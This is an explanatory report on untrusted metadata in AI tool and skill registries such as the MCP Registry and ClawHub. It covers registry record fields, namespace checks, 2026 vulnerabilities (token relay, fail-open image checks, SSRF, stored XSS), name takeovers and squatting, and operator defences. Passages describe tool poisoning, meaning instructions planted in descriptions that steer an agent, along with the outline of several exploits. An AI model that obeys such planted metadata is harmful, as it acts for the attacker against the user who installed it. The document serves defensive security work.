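# Untrusted metadata in AI tool and agent registries: how it reaches users and what operators can do

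## What AI tool registries publish and who reads it

An AI tool registry is a public catalogue of programs and written instructions that extend what AI applications can do. The person or account that submits an entry is its publisher, and other people find and install the entry. For each version of an entry, the registry stores a record containing a name, a description, links, the software's location and instructions for starting it. Publishers write almost all of this themselves. The registry shows what they write to strangers, supplies it to programs and, by routes that are easy to overlook, passes it to language models. Engineers call such text untrusted because the operator who stores and displays it did not write it and cannot assume that its author meant well.

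Many entries are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Its documentation, quoted in InfoQ's *Introducing the MCP Registry* (2025), compares it to a USB-C port, which lets one plug work with many devices. An MCP server is a program, running on the user's machine or at a remote address, that offers tools through MCP, such as searching a database or sending an email. The user's AI application, such as a code editor or desktop assistant, is the client (some sources call it the host). *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The client requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name and input format, along with a description in ordinary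 language if the author wrote one. The client passes this information to the language model, which selects a tool and fills in the inputs. The client then calls the tool and returns the result to the model.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Its core is a text file called SKILL.md. Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party* that a skill with little or no executable code can still have real effects, because the agent that follows it can run shell commands, reach the network and use credentials. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found some form of skills system in nine of them.

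An agent card describes a whole agent to other agents and to directories that list agents. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, Google's Agent Registry accepts cards of up to 10 KB in the Agent2Agent (A2A) format and lets users search the "skills" in them by keyword. These "skills" are a list of the agent's abilities, not folders of instructions.

AI tool registries arose because people could not find the tools they needed. For example, Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that an agent could use to send an email through Gmail. The projects they came from had anywhere from 0 to 1,015 stars on GitHub, which hosts most of this code. By early 2025, several companies and volunteers ran their own catalogues. That February, the two creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) asked the teams behind PulseMCP (one such catalogue) and Goose (an AI agent) to help build a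 central one. In its launch post, the MCP project described the result as a "primary source of truth" for the other catalogues to build on.

Some registries hold the files they list. For example, Xiong and Zhang could read each skill's file list and full text from its listing on ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The official MCP Registry holds no software, and its working group calls it "a metadata catalog, not a package registry" in Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*. The registry's records point to packages on npm (the main public store of JavaScript code), on PyPI (the equivalent for Python) or in container registries such as Docker Hub, which store programs bundled with everything they need to run. Other catalogues have no submission step. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* explains that a skill appears on skills.sh once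 people install it from its author's GitHub repository, and SkillsMP runs a scraper that collects skills from GitHub. An operator that holds the files can scan and delete them, but one that holds pointers can delete only the pointer, and the package stays on npm for anyone who knows its name.

### The fields of a server record

Suppose a developer with the GitHub account `harbourlight` has written a server that looks up tide times. To list it in the official MCP Registry, she submits a description of it in a file called `server.json`.

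Her `name` field is `io.github.harbourlight/tides`. The registry ties the part before the slash, the namespace, to a verified GitHub account or internet domain, and she chooses the part after it. Her `description` is "Tide times and heights for ports around the North Sea". She can also add a `title`, "North Sea Tides", as a friendlier label. The registry's code from that September (pkg.go.dev, 2025) allows 200 characters for the name and 100 for the description. The description limit still held in summer 2026, when Bharti (2026) measured how often such texts change for *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*.

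The registry limits the length and form of these fields but does not review their content. Nordic APIs' *Working With The Official MCP Server Registry API* shows a live record for a database server whose description was still the template sentence, with its blank unfilled.

Three more fields hold links and images. `websiteUrl` gives a home page, `repository` links to the source code, and `icons` lists pictures for clients to display. The developer chooses every address, and some links no longer work. Kraishan (2026) collected the entire registry in August 2026 for *Same Name, Different Server*. Of its 21,643 servers, 17,190 listed a usable GitHub address for their code, and 2,548 pointed to repositories that no longer resolved.

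The `packages` field specifies the software to install and run on a user's machine. Her record lists npm as the package registry, `harbourlight-tides` as the package, and 1.0.0 as the version. It also specifies how the client and the program exchange messages. The official registry accepts packages only from certain public sources: npm, PyPI, NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET), five container registries, and release files on GitHub or GitLab. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a mirror of the official rules, gives the full list.

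In each package entry she can set start-up arguments, the options that follow a program's name on the command line, and environment variables, which are named settings that the program reads when it starts. The tide server needs one variable, `TIDES_API_KEY`, which she marks as required and secret so that a client asks the user for it and hides the value. Each argument also has a free-text description. MongoDB's record in the official MCP Registry, for example, describes one option as allowing requests to override configuration values. An operator who cleans only the main description leaves much of the publisher's text untouched.

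If the developer also runs the server, she adds a `remotes` entry with its web address. The address can contain blanks for the user to fill in, such as a customer number. The entry can also specify headers, such as an API key, for the client to send with each request. A record may have packages, remote addresses or both. In Kraishan's census, 73.1% of version records declared packages and 35.9% declared remote addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Remote Servers* states that the registry does not check that a publisher controls the remote address.

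The last part of a record is a free-form block for whatever else the publisher wants to include. It sits under a fixed key in the record's `_meta` field and can hold up to 4 KB (4,096 bytes) of structured data. The registry rejects a submission with a larger block, and silently drops anything in `_meta` under another key. The published rules don't specify what the block may contain. Stacklok's *Registry JSON schema*, which documents the company's own registry format built on the official one, uses the block for network permissions, tags, tool names, star counts and a "tier" whose values include "Official". Those entries are Stacklok's judgement as a registry operator, but if an unknown publisher puts "Official" in the same place, it is only that publisher's claim.

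The registry itself adds little to a record. When a program requests one, the registry wraps it in an outer layer with a second `_meta` field, which gives the status (active, deprecated or deleted), the dates of publication and last update, and whether this is the latest version. A website that confuses the inner field with the outer one will present a publisher's claims as the registry's own. The `publishedAt` date applies to the version, although the rules describe it as the time of the server's first publication. Bharti compared two snapshots and found that the date had changed for all 225 servers with a new version between them. The date is therefore not evidence of how long a publisher has been around.

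A record contains no tool descriptions because the format has no field for them. Kraishan found no tool definitions in the registry's 72,606 version records. Visitors can learn what the server is for from the developer's 100-character text about tides. The longer descriptions that a model uses to decide when to call each tool come from the running server after installation, so even perfect screening of the records would not check them.

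### Three readers

People, client programs and language models all read registry metadata. A person in a browser sees a page built from the name, title, description, icons and links, and decides whether to trust the listing. A client program uses the packages, arguments, variables and remote addresses to set up either a command that runs on the user's machine or a connection to someone else's machine.

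When a server is connected, the client passes the server's tool descriptions to the model. For skills, the client typically shows the model an index of names and short descriptions first, and the model opens the full text only of the skills it selects. The agent Pi, in *Harness Engineering*, works this way and opens the text with its ordinary file-reading tool. *Skill Roulette* (2026) treats this choice as a separate step, in which the agent decides from the metadata alone whether to load the instructions. So the publisher's one or two sentences about a skill both advertise it to people and cue the model to use it.

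Models also read registries before anything is installed, when a user asks an agent to find a suitable tool. For *Skill-Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code search ClawHub for help with a spreadsheet task, and it recommended 11 different skills over three runs. They want agents rather than developers to decide what to install, but acknowledge that their own procedure does not consider security. *SkillSeek* (2026) gives agents a lookup tool that searches a marketplace-sized pool by name, description and a few machine-generated tags, and returns five skills. An agent that queries the official registry directly can receive the whole record, including the 4 KB block that most people never see.

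| Part of the listing | Person in a browser | Client program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, title, description | Yes | Yes, as labels | If an agent searches the registry |
| Website, repository, icons | Yes, as links and images | Icons, on its own screens | If an agent searches the registry |
| Packages, arguments, variables | Sometimes, as set-up instructions | Yes, as a command to run | If an agent searches the registry |
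| Remote address, headers | Sometimes | Yes, as a connection | If an agent searches the registry |
| Publisher's 4 KB block | If the site displays it | If the client uses it | If an agent searches the registry |
| Tool descriptions (from the running server) | Rarely | Yes, to pass on | Yes |
| Skill's name and description | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the index |
| Skill's full text | On some sites | Yes, as files | When the model opens the skill |

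### What a stranger with a new account can do

The attacker who concerns a registry operator most is someone with a new account, no stolen passwords and no access to the registry's systems. On the official registry, a GitHub account is enough to obtain a namespace. Under that namespace, the attacker can fill every publisher field with any text that fits the limits, link to any website and name any remote address. The attacker can also upload a package to npm and list it. If the registry's checks work, the attacker cannot publish in someone else's namespace, change another publisher's record or edit the fields that the registry writes. Publishing is even easier on a site that gathers skills from GitHub, because the attacker never deals with the operator.

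Metadata can do some harm without a malicious program. A careless web page may run part of a description as code in a visitor's browser. A link may lead to a counterfeit download page. Instructions aimed at a model may change what it does after it reads the description, which researchers call tool poisoning. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, group such cases as manipulation before execution, because they can steer an agent before it calls any tool. They sorted known attacks by which party could stop each one first, and found the registry and supply-chain layer among the least defended.

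The other harm comes from the software that a record points to. Kraishan notes that once a server is installed, it can log in with the user's credentials, open the user's files and reach whatever the user's machine can reach on the network. An accurate record can point to a program that abuses this access, and checking the record's text, however carefully, won't reveal the abuse. Hostile code harms people who install it, while hostile metadata can harm someone who only looked at the page, or whose agent did.

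The distinction is less clear in two cases. Start-up arguments are metadata, but they change what a program does, so a client that copies them without checking them lets the publisher configure the user's machine. In a skill, the text is itself the product. Xiong and Zhang searched the readable skills on ClawHub for wording connected with privileged actions, such as running commands or using credentials, and found it in 85.06% of them. Such wording does not prove bad intent, since a skill for managing servers has to mention commands, but it does mean that a skill registry cannot treat the instructions as mere documentation and accept them without review.

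### The official registry's division of labour

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft. Its maintainers intend it mainly for aggregators, which are catalogues that copy records from another registry and show them to their own users. An aggregator that offers the same programming interface as the original is called a subregistry, and a company may run a private one for its staff. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* recommends that aggregators collect new records perhaps once an hour and add ratings or curation, and that clients read from those aggregators instead of the official registry. No technical barrier enforces this, since anyone can read the official registry's interface without logging in, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators*.

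The maintainers check namespaces, enforce limits on length and format, and remove spam or malicious entries by hand. Their charter bars them from ranking servers on anyone's behalf. They leave security scanning to the upstream package registries and downstream aggregators.

That plan has two gaps. Package registries scan packages but not the server.json record, so checking the record's text is left to the aggregators, and the documentation says only that they "can" add checks. Also, a server that exists only at a remote address has no package to scan. Remote addresses are common. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found 49,562 servers in the registry on 24 October 2026, of which 31,326 were active and had a usable remote address, though some of those may also offer a package.

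In late November 2026, fourteen months after the launch, the documentation still carried the preview notice warning of breaking changes and data resets. The working group's April 2026 charter lists general availability of the interface without a target date. The registry has grown rapidly during the preview. Bharti counted 3,510 active servers at the end of April and 18,966 at the end of July, and Kraishan counted a total of 21,643 in August. On those figures, the registry then gained about 28,000 servers in roughly two months, or several hundred a day.

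| Catalogue | Entries | Time of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | 49,562 servers | October 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| Glama | 61,213 server listings | 2026 | Tang and colleagues |
| PulseMCP | 22,021 server listings | 2026 | Tang and colleagues |
| Smithery | 10,338 server listings | 2026 | Tang and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | over 4 million skill files | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
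| SkillNet | over 500,000 skills | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| ClawHub | over 85,000 skills | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| skills.sh | over 45,000 skills | undated | Vercel |

These totals measure different things. SkillsMP counts files that its scraper found, whether or not their authors meant to publish a skill there. Server catalogues also overlap heavily. Tang and colleagues gathered 414,733 listings from 17 marketplaces. Of these, 368,754 led to a working code repository, and they represented 124,267 separate projects. The average project therefore appears about three times, on sites whose operators may never have dealt with its author.

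## Checking who may publish under a name

An aggregator that copies a listing relies on whatever the first registry did to check who wrote it. The official MCP Registry runs two such checks. Before the developer of the tide server can publish `io.github.harbourlight/tides`, she must prove that she controls the GitHub account `harbourlight`. The npm package in her record must also carry a label that matches the server's name.

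### Proving control of a namespace

According to the Model Context Protocol's authentication guide, publishers who use a GitHub account get names that begin with `io.github.`, and those who use a domain they own publish under that domain in reverse, such as `com.example` for example.com.

The simplest method is to sign in with GitHub. The developer runs the registry's publishing program, `mcp-publisher`, which displays a web address and a short code. She opens the address, signs in to GitHub and enters the code. GitHub then issues an access token, a string of characters that stands in for her password, and the program passes it to the registry. The registry issues its own token, which lasts five minutes and lets her publish only under `io.github.harbourlight/`. GCVE's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026), a security advisory about the registry, describes this exchange.

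Organisations on GitHub also have namespaces, and only an Owner of the organisation may publish there. The registry used to accept ordinary members, so anyone who belonged to an organisation could publish or overwrite servers in its name. In late November 2026 the interactive sign-in could not grant organisation namespaces at all, because the type of token it uses cannot read memberships and GitHub returns an empty list. The registry treats anyone with an empty list as owning no organisations. This is annoying for Owners, who have to use another method, but it is safer for a security check to wrongly refuse an Owner than to wrongly accept someone else.

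Many projects publish automatically from GitHub Actions, the GitHub service that runs jobs such as tests and releases. A job can ask GitHub for a short-lived identity token under a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). GitHub signs the token, which identifies the repository and its owner. The registry checks the signature and lets the job publish under the owner's namespace. The project therefore doesn't need to store a long-lived registry password or key that could be stolen.

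The Model Context Protocol's guide to automated publishing warns that a registry token for an organisation can be used to overwrite any server under the organisation's name, not only the one in the repository where the job ran. If the organisation stores an access token as an ordinary repository secret, everyone who can write to that repository can run a job that uses it. The guide recommends storing the token in a protected environment that only reviewed code can reach, and ideally having a person approve each publication. It also warns against jobs that run an outsider's proposed code with access to the project's secrets.

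ClawHub has a narrower rule for its plugins (packages that extend an agent). OpenClaw's *Publishing* explains that a package's manager names one GitHub repository and one workflow file, and ClawHub accepts identity tokens only from that combination. A neglected side project in the same organisation therefore cannot publish the package. The first release still needs an ordinary sign-in, because the package has to exist before anyone can set up this rule for it. This looks like the better design for a new registry, since most publishers release a given package from one place.

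Domain owners use a pair of cryptographic keys to prove that they control a domain. The owner keeps the private key and publishes the public key as a text record for the domain in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. To log in, the publishing program signs the current time with the private key. The registry looks up the public key and verifies the signature. It rejects the login if the signed time differs from its own clock by more than 15 seconds, so that an intercepted signature can't be reused for long.

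An owner who prefers not to change the DNS settings can put the same public key in a file on the domain's website, at the fixed path `/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth`. The registry fetches the file over an encrypted connection and doesn't follow redirects. If it did, and the website forwarded visitors to any address they requested, the registry might accept a stranger's key as the owner's.

| Method | What it shows | Who else could pass |
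|---|---|---|
| GitHub sign-in | The person controls the account today | Anyone who has taken over the account or its name |
| GitHub workflow token | The job ran in one of the owner's repositories | Anyone who can change what such a job runs |
| DNS record | The person holds a key that the domain's DNS settings list | Anyone who can edit those settings, or who kept an old key |
| Key file | The person holds a key that the website lists | Anyone who can place a file at that address |

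The registry tries every valid key it finds in a domain's DNS records, so a contractor who left with a private key can keep publishing until someone deletes the matching record.

### The label inside the package

Without a further check, a publisher who controls a namespace could use it to list somebody else's software. A stranger could publish `io.github.stranger/tides` and point it at the developer's npm package, or at a well-known company's. The registry therefore looks inside the package for the server's full name. Container images carry the name in a label called `io.modelcontextprotocol.server.name`, and npm packages carry it in a field of their description file.

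Only someone who can publish `harbourlight-tides` on npm can put the name there. A match shows that whoever controls the package agreed to this listing, which ties the npm account to the GitHub account. It doesn't show what the code does. The registry also doesn't check remote addresses, so a publisher can still list another company's remote server as their own.

### What a verified name shows

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan describe the limits of these checks in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). They worry that users will take a listing in the official registry as a sign of vetting, although listing requires no code review, security audit or malware scan. They give the example of Slack, the workplace chat service, which had no official MCP server when they wrote. PyPI offered two unofficial packages called `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, and users could not tell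 from either install command that Slack had not made the package.

A verified namespace would help with this, up to a point. Slack could publish its server under a name based on its domain, and a user who knows the domain could recognise it. But someone else could open a GitHub account with "slack" in its name and publish from there. The registry would verify that name too, because the person controls the account.

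The check ties each listing to an account that an operator can block, but it does not establish who the account holder is or whether the software is safe. The attacker with a new account, described earlier, passes it without faking anything. Some catalogues also have a person decide what to list. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers to publish to the official registry first and then email GitHub to request a listing in its own catalogue.

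### A token that several registries accepted

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists four security advisories for the registry's software in 2026. One concerns stored cross-site scripting on the registry's website, which lets text saved by one user run as code in another user's browser. The other three concern the identity checks, and each resulted from a design choice that other operators could easily make.

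The first, CVE-2026-44428, involved the identity tokens from GitHub Actions. Such a token has an "audience" field for its intended recipient, so that a service can refuse tokens meant for somebody else. OSV's *GHSA-95c3-6vvw-4mrq* (2026) explains that the publishing program always requested the audience `mcp-registry`, whichever registry the developer had chosen. Every registry that ran the same software accepted that value. An attack would have gone like this:

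1. The developer's automated job publishes to some other registry, such as a company's test copy or one that an attacker runs.
2. That registry receives her GitHub identity token, as it must in order to log her in.
3. Before the token expires, the registry's operator sends it on to the official registry.
4. The official registry finds a genuine GitHub signature and the audience it expects. It issues the operator a token for publishing under `io.github.harbourlight/`.

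The attacker could then publish a new version of her tide server. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity, 2.1 out of 10, because the victim must use the automated method and first send a token to a hostile or compromised registry. That rating seems fair if there is one main registry, but the MCP project encourages organisations to run their own, and each registry running the shared code could have impersonated its publishers to all the others.

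Version 1.7.6 fixed the flaw in May 2026. The advisory recommends an audience value unique to each registry, which the publishing program requests and the registry verifies. An operator can test for the flaw by logging in to one copy of the software and trying the resulting token on a second copy, which should reject it.

### A check that gave way under load

CVE-2026-45781 concerned the label in container images. The registry reads this label by fetching the image's details from a store such as Docker Hub. It did so anonymously, and Docker Hub limits anonymous visitors to 100 such requests every six hours from one internet address, after which it returns a "too many requests" error.

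When it received this answer, the registry skipped the label check and accepted the record. The programmers had done this on purpose, so that Docker Hub's limits would not block honest publishers. GCVE reproduces their comment in the code: "we prioritize UX [user experience] over strict validation during high traffic".

An attacker could use up the registry's allowance of Docker Hub requests alone. The registry accepted up to 180 submissions a minute from one address, and each submission that named a container image used one request, even if the registry then rejected it for lacking a label. At that rate, submissions without the label would exhaust the allowance in about 33 seconds. The attacker could then submit a record that named a respected company's image, and the registry would store it unchecked. Docker Hub also refuses requests from busy addresses in ordinary traffic, so the registry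 sometimes skipped the check even when there was no attack.

The person who reported the flaw tested it on a private copy of the registry software, with a stand-in for Docker Hub, and sent nothing to the live registry. The copy rejected a record when the stand-in returned "not found", but accepted the same kind of record when the stand-in returned "too many requests".

He considered the flaw medium severity, but the maintainers rated it low (3.5 out of 10). They reasoned that the attacker stays within their own namespace and that users still receive the genuine image. The attacker could already list a hostile image of their own, so the flaw mainly let an unknown publisher display a trusted name beside their listing. However, the attacker's record also supplies the start-up arguments, so the installation may still be harmful even though the image is genuine.

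The registry's checks for npm, PyPI and NuGet packages already refused a submission when the package store did not answer properly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) lists the container check as fixed in version 1.7.9 and classes the weakness as "failing open". Operators should refuse a submission when they cannot complete a check, and tell the publisher to try again later. Signing in to Docker Hub would also give the registry an allowance that anonymous traffic cannot use up. If refusing is too disruptive, the registry can keep the record hidden and repeat the check when the store recovers.

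Fixing the code affects only new submissions, so an operator who finds a gap like this one should also run the fixed check on every record accepted while the gap was open.

### A domain check that could look inward

The third flaw, CVE-2026-44430, arose from how the registry fetches the key file. To verify a domain, the registry must connect to whichever machine the domain name points to. The domain's owner chooses that machine, and can choose one inside the registry's own network. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes a server send a request that the outsider could not send directly. In a cloud data centre, the internal machines may include administration panels and services that give passwords to other programs.

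The maintainers knew about the danger, and in late April 2026 they added a filter that looked up the domain's address and refused it if it was private or internal. The registry then connected to the exact address it had checked, so the domain's owner could not swap in another after the check. But the filter had a gap, which Corgea's *MCP Registry has an unauthenticated SSRF* traces to the standard functions the programmers used to recognise internal addresses.

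Some addresses in the newer internet format, IPv6, contain an address in the older format, IPv4, and certain networks extract the IPv4 address and deliver the traffic there. The standard functions did not recognise these IPv6 addresses as internal, even when the IPv4 address inside was. A domain could therefore point to an IPv6 address that passed the filter but led to an internal machine.

The registry made the connection before it verified any signature, so the attacker needed neither an account nor a valid key, and the address filter was the only barrier. The registry could not have verified the signature first, because it needs the key in the file to do so.

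The attack worked only if the registry's network unpacked such addresses, as networks commonly do where machines have only IPv6. The internal machine also had to accept encrypted connections, which most services that hand out cloud passwords do not. The registry read at most 4 KB of any reply. An attacker would most likely have used the flaw to map the internal network by comparing error messages. The reporter pointed to a similar flaw elsewhere that had scored 8.5 out of 10, but OSV's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) rates this one at 6.3, or medium. Version 1.7.7 fixed it in May 2026.

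Adding the missing address ranges to the filter, as the report proposed, closes this gap, but the filter still depends on a complete list. It would be safer to run the fetching program on a machine that cannot reach the internal network, because then a range missing from the list would not expose that network. The same applies to any other part of a registry that visits addresses from a record, such as a program that downloads icons or tests links.

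### When an account or domain changes hands

Even a perfect check proves only that the publisher controlled the account or domain on the day of the check. People delete or rename accounts and let domains lapse, while their listings remain. A stranger may then be able to take the old name, and the unchanged listing will lead users to the stranger's software.

In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) measured how often this could happen. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries in late June and early July 2025. Two of the registries, npm and Smithery, host the software themselves. The other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and PulseMCP) mainly publish links, and 99.16% of their 52,539 servers were in public GitHub repositories. Li and Gao visited each link and then checked on GitHub whether the account named in it still existed.

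Researchers found 1,379 dead links in registry listings. In 212 cases, the account no longer existed either, and its name was available. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days. An attacker could register the name and recreate the repository, so that anyone following the old link would reach the attacker's version.

Renamed accounts are harder to notice because their links still work. GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, but it also lets anyone claim the old account name. If someone claims it and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the forwarding stops and visitors get that person's code instead. Li and Gao found 304 listings vulnerable to this. In 139 cases, the same catalogue also had a newer entry under the account's new name, so a user might see two entries for one server and pick the vulnerable one.

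| Catalogue | Dead links | Open through deleted accounts | Open through renamed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 5 | 155 |
| PulseMCP | 0.14% | 1 | 1 |

The 516 listings are about 1% of all listings on the four sites. They create an opportunity for attack, but Li and Gao did not register any of the names or report that anyone else had. The figure for deleted accounts may be slightly high, since GitHub also returns "not found" during the 90-day wait. Judging by PulseMCP's numbers, a catalogue can probably keep the problem very small.

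The study also found that some developers had exposed their GitHub access tokens on mcp.so. The site let developers add an example configuration for their server and offered a template with a blank for a token, which some filled in with their own. Among 5,659 configurations, Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens, five of which still worked. Such a token can let a stranger edit the developer's repositories without waiting for an account to lapse. Li and Gao used gitleaks, a free scanning tool that recognises these tokens by their format. A registry can run the same scan before it displays a configuration.

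Li and Gao sent mcp.so a list of the affected servers and received no reply, but when they repeated the collection they found only one token, which had expired. They did not report a second count of deleted and renamed accounts. The official registry opened after their study. The nearest evidence for it is Kraishan's census of August 2026, in which about 15% of the GitHub links no longer worked. That is a higher share than on any of the four catalogues in 2025, though a missing repository does not mean that the account name is available.

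The official registry could be more exposed than those catalogues in one respect. It grants `io.github.harbourlight/` to whoever holds the GitHub account name `harbourlight` at login. If the developer deleted her account and a stranger registered the name, the stranger could pass the check and publish a new version of her server. The label check would not prevent this, because the new version could point to the stranger's own npm package with the right label inside. GitHub also gives each account a permanent number that does not pass to the next holder of the name. A registry that stores this number at first publication can refuse a later login under the same name if the number differs.

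Domains raise the same problem. The security company OX Security examined 15,465 listed servers, which used 5,095 different host names, and described the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). It found that 2.3% of the host names no longer led anywhere. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would then receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server, without having to change the registry entry. OX's own article says the servers came from five registries, and Muncaster (2026) names three of them in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*: the official registry, GitHub's, and the marketplace of the coding agent Cline.

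Six domains out of 5,095 is a small number, though OX, which sells security products, presents the results as alarming. But the attack is cheap, and one popular server would be enough to reach many users. A buyer could also add a key to the expired domain's DNS settings and claim any namespace based on that domain.

Operators can repeat their ownership checks with little effort. Li and Gao built a tool, MCPInspect, that tests a link, checks whether the account name is free on GitHub and looks for an empty repository before a user installs anything. A registry could run similar tests on every listing each night. To catch renamed accounts, it also has to compare the address the link finally leads to with the address in the record. When a listing fails a test, the safest response is to hide its install instructions and keep its name reserved until the publisher proves control again.

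Some proofs are harder to repeat. The official guide tells domain owners to remove retired keys, so a missing key does not show that a domain has changed hands. In such cases, a registry can make the proof expire after, say, a year, so that the publisher has to renew it. But many small servers work well for years without attention, and their authors will ignore reminders to renew. The registry could leave those listings in place and show the date of the last successful check.

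### Lookalike names

An attacker who cannot take a name may choose one that resembles it. This is easy with MCP servers because their developers follow no fixed naming convention. Some add `-mcp` or `-mcp-server` to the end of a product's name, and others put `mcp-` in front. Li and Gao call the deliberate use of such variants affix-squatting. Unlike typosquatting, which depends on spelling mistakes, it catches people who type the product's name correctly.

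They found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in these additions. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers, so a user could easily pick the wrong package. This figure doesn't measure how many maintainers are attackers. Most may be honest, since several people can reasonably build a server for the same product.

It also shows why similarity checks are difficult. A registry can strip the usual additions from a new name, compare the rest with existing names and block any match. On npm, this rule would have caught more than 300 groups, with no evidence that any of them was malicious. A registry would do better to send a match to a reviewer only when the new name resembles that of a widely used server or a known company. For other near matches, it would show the verified namespace, which is the only part of the name that a copycat cannot reproduce.

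That protection disappears if the registry does not enforce its own namespaces, as ClawHub found in June 2026. Its plugins can have names such as `@openclaw/security-gate`, where the part before the slash, the scope, indicates the owner. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found scopes on 557 of 1,508 plugins. Unrelated accounts owned 23 plugins under `@openclaw` and `@clawhub`, the scopes that users would take to be official.

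All 23 plugins could run code. According to HEAL Security, several could make payments without asking, run commands on the user's machine or export an agent's configuration. Manifold reviewed them by hand and found nothing malicious. Their owners may have thought that `@openclaw` meant "for OpenClaw". But an attacker could have published a hostile plugin under `@openclaw` to make it look official.

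ClawHub's documentation already required a scope to match its owner. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* says that the official scopes had not been reserved for every package already published. A registry that introduces a naming rule therefore has to apply it to old listings as well as new ones. A single query comparing each package's scope with its owner would have found all 23 plugins.

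Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and by 19 June ClawHub had removed the 23 plugins from its listings and opened a process for disputes over names. Under its rules as of late November, ClawHub rejects any plugin whose scope does not match the publishing account. An owner can transfer a scoped plugin only to the publisher whose name matches the scope.

ClawHub also bars publishers from using "official", "verified", "trusted", "certified" and about a dozen similar terms as topics, the short labels by which users filter skills. It converts each topic to a standard form before checking it, so changing capitals or spacing does not evade the rule, and it rejects invisible characters. The rule takes little effort to enforce and causes few disputes, because hardly anyone has an honest need to call their own listing "verified". However, it covers only topics, so a publisher can still try the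 same words in a description.

Reserving company names is harder, because the registry has to decide who deserves them. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* describes how ClawHub decides. A claimant files a public request with evidence such as a project's history on GitHub, control of a domain, or ownership of the same name on npm. Staff can reserve the name, transfer it, rename or hide the existing listing, ask for more proof, or refuse the request. They consider how people already use the name as well as who has the better claim to it, and they accept claims to names whose owners have deleted their accounts or cannot be reached. Claims to these abandoned names need particular care, because the claimant may be the rightful owner or may be attempting the takeover that Li and Gao described.

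## Validating a record and displaying it on the registry's website

After confirming that the developer controls the `harbourlight` account, the registry checks the record she submitted and stores it. This check is input validation, which decides whether to accept a value. When the registry's website later builds a page from the record for a visitor, it must also rewrite any characters that have a special meaning where the value appears in the page, which is output encoding. In May 2026 the official MCP Registry disclosed a flaw involving both steps that let anyone with a GitHub account run code in the browsers of the registry's visitors.

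### What validation catches

The `server.json` format has a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a record may contain and the kind of value each one takes. A program can check a record against the schema and report every mismatch. Catching some errors requires separate rules, because a record can match the schema and still make no sense.

According to contributors' notes on the registry's code, copied on the hosting site GitCode, many published servers did not match the schema. Many of those that did were impossible to configure, or produced a configuration that contradicted their own documentation. The contributor who described this added a command, `mcp-publisher validate`, that lets developers check a file before submitting it. The sample file in the notes has an empty repository address, a version number written as a range, an argument format that does not exist and a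 missing server address. The command lists all four errors at once, with the position of each.

At first the command was only advisory, and the registry still accepted records that failed the schema. The notes propose making validation compulsory later. A new registry would do better to enforce its schema from the start, because an operator who tightens the rules later has to refuse updates to listings that already work for their users.

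These checks mostly help honest publishers, because an attacker can write a record that matches the schema. The schema requires `websiteUrl` to hold a web address, and an attacker could exploit the flaw of May 2026 using only a web address that contained a double quote.

### A double quote on its way to the browser

The flaw, CVE-2026-44429, is the stored cross-site scripting (stored XSS) case among the registry's four security advisories of 2026. Corgea's *MCP Registry vulnerable to stored XSS in catalogue UI via attribute-quote breakout* reproduces the original advisory, with the relevant pieces of code. A harmless value is enough to follow what happened. Suppose that the developer of the tide server enters this as her website:

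```
https://example.com/tides"data-test=1
```

Visitors get a link to a slightly odd address if everything works. A failure is also harmless, because browsers ignore HTML attributes whose names begin with `data-`.

The registry's server checked that it could parse the address and that the address was absolute (complete, not a path within the registry's own site) and began with `https`. The test value passes these checks. The rules for web addresses require a double quote to be encoded as `%22`, but the standard parser in Go, the language of the registry's server, also accepts the bare character. The web framework's address check accepted it too. The registry then stored the value unchanged.

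When a visitor expands the listing, a script in the page assembles the details panel as one long string of HTML, the language of web pages, and gives the string to the browser. The link to the publisher's website has this form:

```
<a href="ADDRESS">
```

Here `href` is an attribute, a named setting inside a tag, and the quotes mark where its value begins and ends. The programmers passed the publisher's address through their own small function, `escapeHtml`, before inserting it. The function placed the address in an invisible page element as plain text, then read the element back as HTML. Browsers encode special characters when a script does this. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which appears on the screen as a "less than" sign and does not open a tag.

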